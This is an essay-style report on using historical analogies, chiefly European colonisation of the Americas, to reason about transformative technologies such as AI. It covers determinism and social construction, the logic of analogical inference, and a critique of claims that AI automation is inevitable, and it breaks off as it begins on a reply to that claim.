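# Historical analogies for reasoning about transformative technologies

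## The question and the episode in outline

A historical analogy for a new technology is an argument about its likely effects based on a past episode. People use these analogies to judge how much of what happens will come from the technology itself and how much from the decisions of those who build, buy, regulate or refuse it. One such episode is the European exploration and colonisation of the Americas after 1492, including the epidemics that came with it. People now apply these analogies most often to artificial intelligence (AI).

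People turn to history because a new technology has no record. Nobody can run a society twice, with and without the steam engine, to measure the difference. First impressions of a machine are a poor substitute for a record. The political theorist Langdon Winner noted in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that boosters had at some time hailed each of the factory system, the car, the telephone, radio, television and nuclear power as liberating or democratising.

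### Terms

An analogy is an argument that because two cases share some features, they probably share a further one. The better-known case is the source case, and the one the conclusion is about is the target case. If someone reasons from the spread of railways to the spread of computers, railways are the source case and computers are the target case. A metaphor describes one thing as another, as when people call a computer network a highway. It may suggest an analogy without stating one.

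A transformative technology is one whose effects on society people compare with those of the agricultural or industrial revolutions, or of electricity. These comparisons differ greatly, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) separates them into levels designed for AI but based on economic history. Every level involves what the paper calls practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity meets this test because removing it now would probably kill a great many people. The levels differ in how many sides of life the change reaches (breadth) and how large it is for its time (extremity).

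| Level | Scope of the irreversible change | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Equally broad, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

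The bottom row lists no single invention. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that one technology had ever caused change on that scale alone, and they attribute such change to clusters of technologies interacting with other social factors. They add that one critical advance seems to have driven each revolution at first, with the domestication of plants driving the agricultural revolution and steam power the industrial one.

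### The case for determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produced the society of feudal lords and the steam-mill that of industrial capitalists. Part of the view's appeal is that it explains why developed countries become alike. *Momentum*, a technology studies essay that rejects determinism, summarizes the reasoning that because science is the same everywhere, technology and the society that depends on it must be too.

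The most careful defence of Marx's remark is the economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), which splits it into a claim about the order in which technologies appear and a claim about what they do to society. On the order, Heilbroner held that any society that develops productive technology must follow one path, with the hand-mill before the steam-mill and electricity before nuclear power. He offered three pieces of evidence. First, multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same discovery or invention, suggests that inventors work along a common frontier. Second, technology rarely leaps ahead, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. Third, he suggested that many scientists would be willing to forecast technical capabilities in general terms 25 or even 50 years ahead. The third is weak evidence, because being willing to forecast doesn't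 make scientists accurate. Heilbroner claimed only a prima facie case.

His explanation for the sequence is stronger than his evidence for it. A society can build only what it has the knowledge and the workshops to make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam device in antiquity, but it was a toy. Many centuries later, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder. A useful steam engine needed a metalworking industry, which needed specialised trades. Those trades needed capital, which societies accumulated slowly.

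Heilbroner was more guarded about the social effects. Steam power required workers to gather in one place and work under managers while the machine ran, whereas craftsmen with hand tools could work at home when it suited them. Technology therefore shapes the organisation of production, but it does not determine the political system, since the Soviet Union ran similar machinery under a different one. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives us the industrial manager. He borrowed William James's phrase "soft determinism" for this position and treated the problem as specific to a period in which market societies had released technical change before learning to control it.

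The French thinker Jacques Ellul went much further in *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964. "Technique" was his word for efficient methods of every kind, taken as one interlocking whole. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* lists autonomy and self-augmentation among technique's features, and explains that a change to any element alters the whole. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, recounts Ellul's conclusion that technique suppresses the conditions under which people might find a way out of it. Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar who heard the argument at a conference, agreed with much of it but complained that Ellul had made technology into Frankenstein's monster.

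One version of the argument survives Ong's complaint because it doesn't depend on a monster. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner allowed that people may control each separate innovation. But nobody controls the sum of these innovations, according to the university lecture notes *Technological Determinism*. Unintended consequences accumulate, people adapt to them, and those born later take the result for the world as it is. Winner later called this habit "technological somnambulism" (quoted in Hess 2015), meaning that people sleepwalk through the remaking of their daily lives.

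### The case for social construction

The rival view, the social construction of technology, holds that social groups decide, through their choices and conflicts, what form a technology takes and what it does. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) took this view's method from the sociology of science. Sociologists in that field had adopted a rule of symmetry, under which they explained accepted and rejected theories by the same kinds of cause and never said that a theory won because it was true. Applied to machines, the rule means never saying that a design won because it worked best, since what counted as "working" was part of what people were arguing about.

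Pinch and Bijker's example is the bicycle, a case the historian Thomas Hughes (1991) summarises in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. In the late nineteenth century, sports cyclists, touring cyclists, women and elderly men each needed a bicycle to solve different problems, and makers built different machines in response. Nobody at the time could tell which designs would last. Pinch and Bijker call this openness "interpretative flexibility" and the process that ends it "closure".

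The air tyre shows how closure works. *The Social Construction*, another set of lecture notes, says that the tyre was unpopular at first because people found it ugly and awkward to engineer. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which did not trouble sports cyclists, but they came to accept it when it proved faster. By about 1898, "the bicycle" meant a diamond-framed machine with air tyres. The tyre had succeeded by solving a different problem from the one Dunlop set out to solve. A determinist can still point out that its speed was a physical fact that no group had negotiated.

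Hughes gives a larger example, comparing electricity supply in Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single, cheap system, while greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. The difference came from Acts of Parliament, not from any lag in British physics or engineering. From 1882 on, these Acts kept supply within the boundaries of local authorities, some of them medieval in origin, so that the authorities could regulate or buy it. As a result, London had high electricity costs and low use.

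### Positions in between

Few scholars now defend either view in its pure form. According to a brief review of *Does Technology Drive History?*, Bimber argued in an essay that only a law-like link from technology to society should be called determinism, and that no such theory of history is plausible. The constructivists also have critics. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a paper on their framework, draws on organisational sociology and political economy to add the structural influences that shape what groups can do.

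Although Winner wrote of technology's autonomy, he rejected both naive determinism, which ignores the people behind the machine, and the opposite doctrine that only the social system matters, which treats a power station no differently from a tax law. His example of the mechanical tomato harvester fits neither view. University of California researchers did not intend to concentrate the industry when they developed it, but it cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. His more famous example is weaker. He reported that Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, kept the bridges low so that buses carrying poor and black passengers could not pass. The claim rests on a biography of Moses, and other scholars treat it as an allegation.

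Winner also asked whether some technologies require a particular politics. He thought the atom bomb requires a strict chain of command under any regime. Advocates of solar power made the weaker claim that it is compatible with local democracy. Winner thought that, with most technologies, people have the most choice when they first introduce them, and less as money, equipment and habits build up around them.

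Hughes called this narrowing technological momentum in his book *Networks of Power* (1983). He studied whole systems, including the banks and utilities as well as the dynamos. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes his view that social pressures and technical possibilities jointly shaped how these systems developed. A young system adapts to its surroundings, but once it has investors, trained staff and customers who depend on it, it begins to change those surroundings. A related term is path dependence, which means that an early choice has lasting effects because it becomes hard to reverse. Cities built around the car are a common example. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at the AI company Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many claims of path dependence are probably overstated, because the path taken was often the more viable one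 from the start.

Dafoe has also proposed a way to reconcile the two camps. He observes that scholars who study decisions close up tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find regular patterns. Both may be right at their own scale, because different causes can dominate at different scales. He attributes the long-run patterns to competition between societies.

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe described the constructivist worry that talk of inevitability keeps citizens from imagining alternatives. He replied that people who want to change history need to know where structural forces will resist them, or they will waste their effort. Both sides would benefit from a way to separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works no matter who uses it, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices.

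### The Americas from 1492: a chronology

People had lived in the Americas for more than ten thousand years when Christopher Columbus, a Genoese navigator in Spanish service, reached the Bahamas in October 1492. He was looking for a western route to Asia. He came back in 1493 with settlers for Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to divide newly found lands along a line in the Atlantic. A Portuguese fleet landed in Brazil in 1500.

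The Spanish moved from Hispaniola to Puerto Rico, Jamaica and, in 1511, Cuba. They forced the native Taíno to mine gold and grow food, and the Taíno population collapsed within a generation. Smallpox reached Hispaniola by the end of 1518.

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba to Mexico in 1519. The Aztec empire took tribute from much of the region, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on the site of today's Mexico City. Cortés found allies among the empire's enemies and entered the capital that November. Its people drove the Spaniards out in mid-1520, and smallpox struck the city that autumn. Cortés returned with a force made up mostly of native allies, and Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521 after a long siege.

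In the Andes, the Inca empire had just fought a war of succession when Francisco Pizarro captured the victor, Atahualpa, in November 1532. The Spaniards killed him the next year and occupied Cuzco, the capital. A smaller Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. Epidemics of several diseases continued throughout the century, with especially severe outbreaks in Mexico from 1545 and from 1576.

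The Spanish crown first relied for labour on the encomienda, a grant that entitled a colonist to tribute and work from a given group of native people. The New Laws of 1542 tried to curb these grants and banned the enslavement of native people. Officials came to depend instead on rotating labour drafts. The best known, the mita, sent Andean men to the silver mines of Potosí from the 1570s. Traders also shipped enslaved Africans across the Atlantic from early in the sixteenth century, and in growing numbers as sugar plantations spread.

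Portugal began to settle Brazil in the 1530s. England founded a lasting colony at Jamestown in 1607, France at Quebec in 1608, and the Dutch around present-day New York in the 1620s. All three also took islands in the Caribbean.

### Four parts of the episode

The Americas were a place, not an invention, so the episode as a whole is not analogous to a technology. It has four parts, which are relevant to different questions.

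For discovery, the question is whether someone else would have made the crossing if Columbus had not, and how soon. For competition, it is whether a ruler could stay out of overseas expansion without losing ground to those who joined in, or a society could refuse the newcomers' weapons and ships without losing ground to those who adopted them. For disease, it is how much harm contact itself causes, whatever anyone intends. For conquest and rule, it is how far the outcome depended on alliances, laws and labour systems that people could have arranged differently.

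## How an inference from a past case works

Applying a lesson from the Americas, or from any other episode, to a new technology requires an argument by analogy, and the conclusion of such an argument may be false even when all its premises are true. Philosophers have looked for a rule that separates good analogical arguments from bad ones, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), they have no plausible candidate.

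A person arguing by analogy chooses a source case, matches its features with those of the target, identifies what caused the outcome in the source, and tests whether the same causal relation holds in the target.

### Matching the features

Suppose an office manager in the 1960s wants to know whether computers will concentrate clerical work in a few large buildings. Steam power had drawn craftsmen into factories, as Heilbroner described, so the manager chooses steam as the source case and lists its features next to the computer's.

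The philosopher Mary Hesse devised a table for this purpose in 1966. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, in which someone wonders whether there are people on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, and known similarities of this kind make up the positive analogy. The Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none, and known differences make up the negative analogy. The Earth has people, and the person asking doesn't yet know whether the moon does. Features of the source with an unknown counterpart in the target make up the neutral analogy. The manager's table might look like this:

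| Feature | Steam engine in a factory | Computer in an office | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Too high for a single worker | Too high for a single worker | Positive |
| Sharing | One machine serves many workers | One machine serves many workers | Positive |
| Reach | Shafts and belts carry power a short way | Telephone lines can carry data between cities | Negative |
| Place of work | Workers gather around the machine | Unknown | Neutral |

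Neutral features move into one of the other groups as people learn more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which matched hydrogen well. Features that had been neutral turned out to be negative when physicists applied the model to atoms with more than one electron.

Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal and the relations down a column vertical. She required some observable similarities across the rows, and she required the relations down the source column to be causal, so that the shared features help to bring about the feature being inferred. She also rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack an essential feature of the source. For example, physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, but under Hesse's criteria the comparison became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid,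 is not conserved.

The causal requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning, as it did the fluid. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his argument as reasonable because the correlation was so strong. Franklin ended by asking for an experiment to test the inference, which isn't an option for a forecaster who compares whole societies.

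### Why shared causes count for more than likeness

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) used the example of comparing a battery to a reservoir. The analogy works because both store potential energy and release it to power something else. Both may also be cylindrical, but sharing a shape doesn't strengthen the analogy and differing in shape doesn't weaken it. More generally, Gentner claimed that people carry over relations between objects and discard the objects' own attributes.

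People don't carry over every relation, either. In the comparison of the atom with the solar system, the sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but people transfer only the difference in mass to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner's explanation is that mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a connected system with force, distance and motion. If the attraction weakened, the planet would move further away, and if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. She called the preference for connected relations the systematicity principle. She used the term "mere appearance matches" for comparisons that share attributes but no relations, such as saying that a sunflower looks like the sun. These explain very little. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) still defines an analogy by its relations, whether or not the things compared look alike.

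Gentner's principle describes how people interpret analogies, but it is a less reliable test of whether their conclusions are sound. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and some have argued that simple life is therefore possible on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so life was more likely on ancient Mars. The closer structural match gives the weaker argument here because one of the shared features is a cause that makes the conclusion less likely.

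Paul Bartha's 2010 account begins with the causes and sets two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the outcome. The second, potential for generalisation, requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. The account also covers mathematics, where the connection is a proof. For example, a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge the suggestion, a mathematician asks whether the assumptions used in the proof about rectangles could hold in three dimensions.

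Bartha's first condition requires the office manager to explain why steam gathered workers together. If it did so because an engine cost too much for one worker to own, the analogy supports a forecast of large central offices, since the same was true of computers in the 1960s. If it did so because belts and shafts could carry power only a short way, the analogy doesn't support that forecast, since telephone lines let workers use a distant computer. The forecast depends on which explanation is right, even though the history and the list of similarities are the same in both cases.

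An argument that meets Bartha's conditions establishes only that its conclusion has what philosophers call prima facie plausibility, meaning that the idea deserves investigation. It doesn't establish how probable the conclusion is, which someone deciding how much to spend on office buildings needs to know.

### A formula for the strength of an analogy

The following formula is this report's own illustration, and it is only the ordinary rule for averaging over two possibilities:

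P = r·p + (1 − r)·b

P is the probability of the outcome in the target case, and r is the probability that the source's causal mechanism also operates there. The outcome has probability p if the mechanism operates in the target and b if it does not.

Suppose two of the manager's colleagues both put p at 0.9, because workers nearly always gather when the work must be done beside one shared machine. Both put b at 0.2, since firms sometimes centralise for other reasons, such as easier supervision. They disagree about whether computer work must be done beside the machine. The first colleague thinks it probably must and sets r at 0.8, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The second sets r at 0.3 and gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The first would plan for large offices and the second would not, although they agree about what happened in the age of steam.

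Most disputes over historical analogies are about r. The value of p depends mainly on evidence about the past, which both sides can read, and b is what a person would have guessed without knowing about the source case. Only r connects the two cases, and people are arguing about it when one side lists similarities and the other lists differences. Even a disagreement among historians over what caused the original outcome tends to become a disagreement about r, because some causes are more likely to recur than others.

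Refuting an analogy doesn't show that its conclusion is false. If a critic proves that the mechanism is absent, r is zero and P equals b, which is 0.2 in this example. And if p and b are equal, the source case doesn't change P, however closely it resembles the target.

### Testing for the mechanism in the target

The formula treats a mechanism as either present or absent, but real cases can differ in other ways. Economists face this problem when they test a policy on one population and want to predict its effect on another. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, separates three levels at which the populations can differ. The first is background conditions. For example, smaller classes might help pupils less in a district with worse teachers. The second is how strongly, and in which direction, a factor acts. Khosrowi imagines extra lessons that help pupils in one place but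 harm them in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need the lessons. At the third level, a causal path that exists in one population is missing from the other. Adjusting for differences in background conditions is useful only if the two deeper kinds of difference are small.

Investigating the target thoroughly enough to rule out these differences can make the analogy redundant, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle. If the manager can confirm that the mechanism operates only by watching where computer users end up working, the manager already has the answer and no longer needs the comparison with the steam engine. An analogy is useful only when partial knowledge of the target is enough to support it.

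The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a solution called comparative process tracing. An investigator works out the mechanism in the source, then compares source and target only at the late stages through which any effect must pass. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes it, so the figures alone could not show whether aflatoxin was a cause. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, analogy and comparative process tracing*, regards Steel's method as similar in spirit to the older work on analogy but more detailed.

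Khosrowi doubts that the method helps with forecasts. In the aflatoxin case, the exposure and the suspected effect had both already occurred in the target population, and the task was to connect them. When someone predicts the effects of a policy that has not been introduced there, neither has occurred. Khosrowi argues that the statistical data economists prefer cannot show whether the two populations are similar enough, and suggests that they also consider qualitative evidence. A forecast about a technology that few people use yet faces the same difficulty. The manager could still ask the first firms to rent computer time whether their clerks work beside the machine or connect to it by telephone line. That evidence bears directly on r and is available long before anyone can count office buildings.

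Knowledge of mechanisms has limits even in medicine, where researchers can run controlled trials. Howick and Aronson point out that it is often incomplete, that it may not apply outside the laboratory, and that mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. They still recommend using it to reduce the problem of extrapolation, though they think nothing can remove that problem entirely. Historians have much less evidence about causes than pharmacologists do, so a value of r close to 1 should be rare in history.

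### One case or many

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that scientists can sometimes generalise from one careful experiment if they control their materials and know the background conditions. People studying a historical episode have neither that control nor that knowledge. Many things changed while steam power spread, and nobody can remove them one by one to see which mattered.

Selection also biases inferences from past cases. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, each further property of one has a 0.9 chance of belonging to the other. This would work if the known properties were a random sample, but there is no fixed way to count properties, and people list similarities to defend an analogy or differences to attack it. Source cases are not a random sample either, because people remember the technologies that changed a great deal and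 write fewer books about those that disappointed their backers. Anyone who estimates a new technology's effects from the cases that come to mind will therefore tend to expect too much of it.

Forecasters correct for this with a reference class, a set of roughly similar past cases whose average result serves as the estimate. This method is also called the outside view. LessWrong's *outside view* gives the example of Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. A forecaster who ignored their plans and looked up when students had finished earlier essays would have done better. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investment decisions and found that a reference class performed better than a few analogies already familiar to the investor.

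Student essays and private-equity deals, though, are plentiful and much alike. *The Outside View's Domain*, a philosophical dialogue, includes the objection that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work made the method well known, generalised over things almost as alike as repeated flips of one coin. The objector says that generalising across processes with different internal mechanisms is a different problem. This objection can be raised about transformative technologies. The top level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale contains only the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which are too few to make much of a class. Widening the class to include every invention that people once called revolutionary gives a larger sample, but its members work in very different ways.

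A wide class of this kind can still give an estimate of b, the chance of the outcome when the particular mechanism is absent. A close study of one or two episodes can then give an estimate of p and some of the evidence for r, so the two methods can be used together.

### Structural and contingent consequences

So far the mechanism has been whatever produced the outcome, which for a technology is usually some combination of the machine and the society around it. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), all at Google Research, offer a way to separate the machine from the society. They write about generative AI, which people have compared to the printing press, electricity and steam power. They complain that such comparisons convey scale without specifying which property the two technologies share. Someone who calls AI a new printing press might mean that it spreads text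 more widely, that it upsets established authorities, or that it speeds up cultural change, and each meaning implies a different lesson for governments.

An analyst using their framework identifies a technology's site, governing logic and mechanism. The site is the human activity that the technology affects. The telegraph had different effects at different sites. In news, it shortened the delay between an event and its report, while in commodity markets it reorganised trading. The governing logic is the principle by which the technology organises its material. A library card catalogue and a search engine both follow the logic of an index, which points to where the information is. The mechanism is the physical or computational means of putting that logic into practice, such as the catalogue's paper cards or the search engine's ranking program.

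Qadri and colleagues class a consequence as structural if the mechanism itself produces it, and as contingent otherwise. They class the removal of scribes' copying errors as structural, because the printing press could produce thousands of identical texts. They class the splitting of the Catholic Church as contingent, because it depended on movements to translate religious texts into everyday languages and on political protection from princes.

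The two kinds of consequence call for different remedies. The paper's main example is the loss of provenance, the record of where a claim came from. An index leads its user to a source with an author and an address. A large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, instead composes a probable answer from statistical patterns across all its training text. Qadri and colleagues call this loss structural and conclude that no disclosure rule or redesigned screen can fix it while the mechanism stays the same.

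The paper admits that the line between the two kinds of consequence is contestable. These models are hard to inspect, which may be because of their statistical design, or because of decisions not to invest in ways of examining them and not to publish the training data. The paper's account of provenance raises a similar doubt. Some systems look up documents and then write an answer from them, and the paper accepts that this makes the loss of provenance partial rather than total. A design choice can therefore change the size of a consequence that the paper calls structural. The definition of "structural" is also loose. It covers consequences that a technology cannot operate without making possible, which would include the split in the Church, since the printing press made that possible. The distinction holds up better if "structural" means that the technology cannot operate without producing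 the effect.

### The comparison test

When people disagree about whether a consequence is structural or contingent, comparing cases can help. The first comparison looks at the same technology in different societies. An effect that appears in all of them may be structural, while one that appears in only some is contingent. London's expensive electricity was contingent by this test, because Chicago had cheap power from the same science. Heilbroner's comparison of Soviet and Western industry gives a mixed result, because both had factory managers but their political systems differed.

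The second comparison holds the society constant and varies the technology. If the effect remains when the technology changes, the cause probably lies in the society. For example, the same reader in the same library can look up a fact in an index or ask a language model for it. Only the index routinely leads the reader to a source, which supports the claim that the technology causes the difference. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because the society also changes over time. The number of tomato growers in California fell steeply after the mechanical harvester arrived, but other parts of farming changed in the same decade.

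Passing both comparisons still doesn't prove that an effect is structural. The societies compared may share another cause that nobody thought to vary. For example, Soviet and Western governments both wanted high industrial output, and that goal could explain why both had factory managers just as well as the machinery does. Societies also copy one another, and if ten countries take both a machine and its working practices from the first country to use it, they are closer to one observation than to ten. The best comparison would be between societies that developed the same technology without contact, and the largest known case is the Americas and the Old World before 1492.

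## Independent invention and the two hemispheres

Some people think of inventions as undiscovered land, which exists before anyone sees it and is bound to be reached by somebody. European sailors reached the Americas at least three times without following one another, and these voyages show how far the idea holds even for land.

### Three landfalls

Norse sailors from Greenland built a small settlement at L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland, where tree rings show that they were cutting wood in 1021. Columbus reached the Bahamas in 1492 by a much more southerly route, and there is no good evidence that he knew of the Norse voyages. In April 1500 Pedro Álvares Cabral, leading a Portuguese fleet around Africa to India, swung far out into the Atlantic and came upon Brazil.

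Cabral knew about Columbus, and some historians suspect he was looking for land. But his route came from decades of Portuguese voyages along the African coast, and a Portuguese captain had already rounded the southern tip of Africa in 1488. If Columbus had drowned on the way out, a Portuguese ship would probably still have sighted Brazil within a few decades.

The results were very different. The Norse soon left, and their visit changed almost nothing on either side of the ocean. Their home colony in Greenland had only a few thousand people and could not support a distant settlement against local resistance. Columbus had a royal sponsor, printers spread his report across Europe within months, and rivalry between crowns sped up later voyages. The Portuguese did little in Brazil for thirty years except trade for dyewood, because India was more profitable. Once Europeans had ocean-going ships,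 somebody was very likely to find the land. That likelihood is little guide to what the finders would do there, and nearly five centuries passed between the Norse landfall and Columbus's.

Inventions also differ from land in that their design can depend on who uses them, as the bicycle's did, whereas the coast of Brazil was the same for every sailor. To learn whether separate peoples invent the same machines, one has to compare what they built.

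### The argument from Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this comparison in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people choose now. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. They therefore conclude that AI systems able to replace human workers entirely are inevitable, and that people can choose only whether to hasten them.

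Simultaneous invention is one of two kinds of evidence that support the claim. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for very similar telephones on the same day in 1876. (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025) quotes more examples from the technology writer Brian Potter, including Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

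When Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, their societies had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the two had in common: irrigated and terraced farming, street grids around plazas, the number zero, dyed cotton clothing, currency, large stone buildings, kings, nobles, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

This second kind of evidence is potentially much stronger because the two hemispheres shared no science. Hall and Héroult had never heard of each other, but they had learned the same chemistry and could use the same new electrical generators.

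### What the hemispheres had in common

Farming is the best case for convergence. People reached the Americas before anyone farmed, and around 9,000 years ago farmers in Mexico began to breed maize from a wild grass. Others had domesticated wheat and barley in the Near East, and rice and millet in China. However, the last ice age ended everywhere about 11,700 years ago, and the steadier climate that followed may be a common reason so many peoples took up farming within a few thousand years of one another. People in both hemispheres also domesticated cotton, using different species, and learned to weave and dye it.

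Cities and states also arose independently in the two hemispheres. Teotihuacan, near today's Mexico City, had a street grid and perhaps 100,000 people by about 400 CE. But some of the more specific similarities, in street plans and soldiers, are doubtful. Most Spanish towns in 1519 had crooked medieval streets, and many Maya cities spread out with no grid. The Aztecs had honoured orders of elite warriors, but most of their soldiers were commoners who went home after a campaign. Cortés's men were adventurers hoping for a share of the plunder.

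The use of zero is a real similarity between the hemispheres rather than between these two societies. The clearest early evidence of it in the Americas comes from the Maya and their neighbours, who used zero in calendar dates. Zero reached Spain from India through Arabic mathematics, and Spain's farming and writing also came from elsewhere. The comparison is therefore between two large families of societies and counts as a single observation.

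Money did not appear throughout the Americas. The Aztecs paid for goods with cacao beans and lengths of cotton cloth, but the larger Inca empire ran mainly on compulsory labour and state storehouses and made little use of money. Its officials kept accounts on knotted cords and had no writing in the usual sense. Barnett and colleagues hold that certain technological and social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages". Money and writing are two obvious candidates, but the Incas governed millions of people without relying on either.

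Whether cacao beans and silver coins are the same invention depends on how broadly we define the invention. Historians of science have a similar problem, and INSEAD Knowledge describes decades of sometimes fierce debate over when two people have had the same idea. Broad descriptions make convergence easy to find. The essay gives the example of vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved camera-like eyes separately. Both kinds of eye have a lens, an iris and a retina, but in vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot, which the octopus doesn't have. The eyes converged on a broad design but still differ in a way that matters to the animal. A forecast that societies will build "some kind of currency" or "some kind of AI" may be safe because it is so broad, but for the same reason it is not very informative.

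### What they did not have in common

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Craftsmen in Mesoamerica, the region from central Mexico to Central America, put wheels on small clay animals, but archaeologists have found no carts, barrows or potter's wheels there from before 1492. In the Old World, wheeled vehicles appeared from Mesopotamia to northern Europe within a few centuries of 3500 BCE. They spread so quickly that archaeologists still argue over whether more than one society invented them, and the cart may have been invented only once.

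Nobody in the Americas smelted iron. Metalworkers in the Andes and western Mexico made fine objects of gold, copper and bronze, but Aztec warriors edged their weapons with obsidian, a volcanic glass. Andean traders sailed large balsa rafts along the Pacific coast, but no American society is known to have built ships for regular ocean crossings. No animal pulled a plough or a cart, and the largest domestic animal, the llama, carried light loads in the Andes.

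The claim about order does worse than the claim about content. These approximate dates compare the Near East with Mesoamerica:

| Development | Near East | Mesoamerica |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 9000 BCE | 8000–7000 BCE |
| Smelted copper | 5000 BCE | 700 CE |
| Wheeled transport | 3500 BCE | None before 1492 |
| Cities | 3500 BCE | 500 BCE |
| Writing | 3300 BCE | By 300 BCE |
| Widespread iron | After 1200 BCE | None before 1492 |

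People in the Near East smelted copper more than a thousand years before they had cities or writing. Mesoamericans had cities, writing and the number zero for centuries before they worked metal. Heilbroner's case for a fixed sequence holds where one technology physically depends on another, as a steam engine requires a metalworking trade. Cities don't depend on copper, so the two could appear in either order.

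### Diamond's explanation

The best-known explanation of these differences is the geographer Jared Diamond's argument in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia had more wild species worth domesticating. By his count, people domesticated 14 large mammals before the twentieth century, and all but the ancestor of the llama and alpaca came from Eurasia. American horses died out about 10,000 years ago. Of the 56 wild grasses with the heaviest seeds, 32 grew in the Mediterranean climate zone of western Eurasia. Productive farming fed people who did not farm, such as smiths, scribes and soldiers, and dense populations produced more inventors.

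Diamond also pointed to the shape of the continents. Eurasia runs mainly east to west, so a crop could spread a long way without meeting a different climate or length of day. The Americas run north to south, with deserts and the narrow, forested isthmus of Panama along the way. Mexico had wheels and Peru had llamas, but the two were never used together. He used similar reasoning to explain why diseases travelled mostly from Eurasia to the Americas.

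Diamond's critics accept that geography mattered but dispute how much it decided. The geographer James Blaut objected that Diamond exaggerated the barriers to the spread of crops, since maize spread from Mexico to both Peru and Canada. The economic historian Joel Mokyr doubted the argument from wild plants, because every crop began with unwanted traits that farmers bred out. Maize is one example, as its wild ancestor has a tiny ear with a few hard seeds. Diamond's factors also favour Eurasia as a whole, so they do much less to explain why the ships came from Spain rather than China.

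Diamond's account is deterministic, but it doesn't support the idea that technology follows a fixed path. If he is right, how similar two societies' technologies became depended on how similar their environments were. People solved the same problem, such as moving heavy goods over land, differently depending on which animals they had. Firms today that buy the same chips and read the same papers work in much more similar environments than Spain and Mexico did, so they may well converge. Their shared inputs would explain that convergence, which has to be shown for each case.

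### Replies to the essay

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* is the most detailed reply. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users. His title compares the essay he is answering to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided in advance who will be saved.

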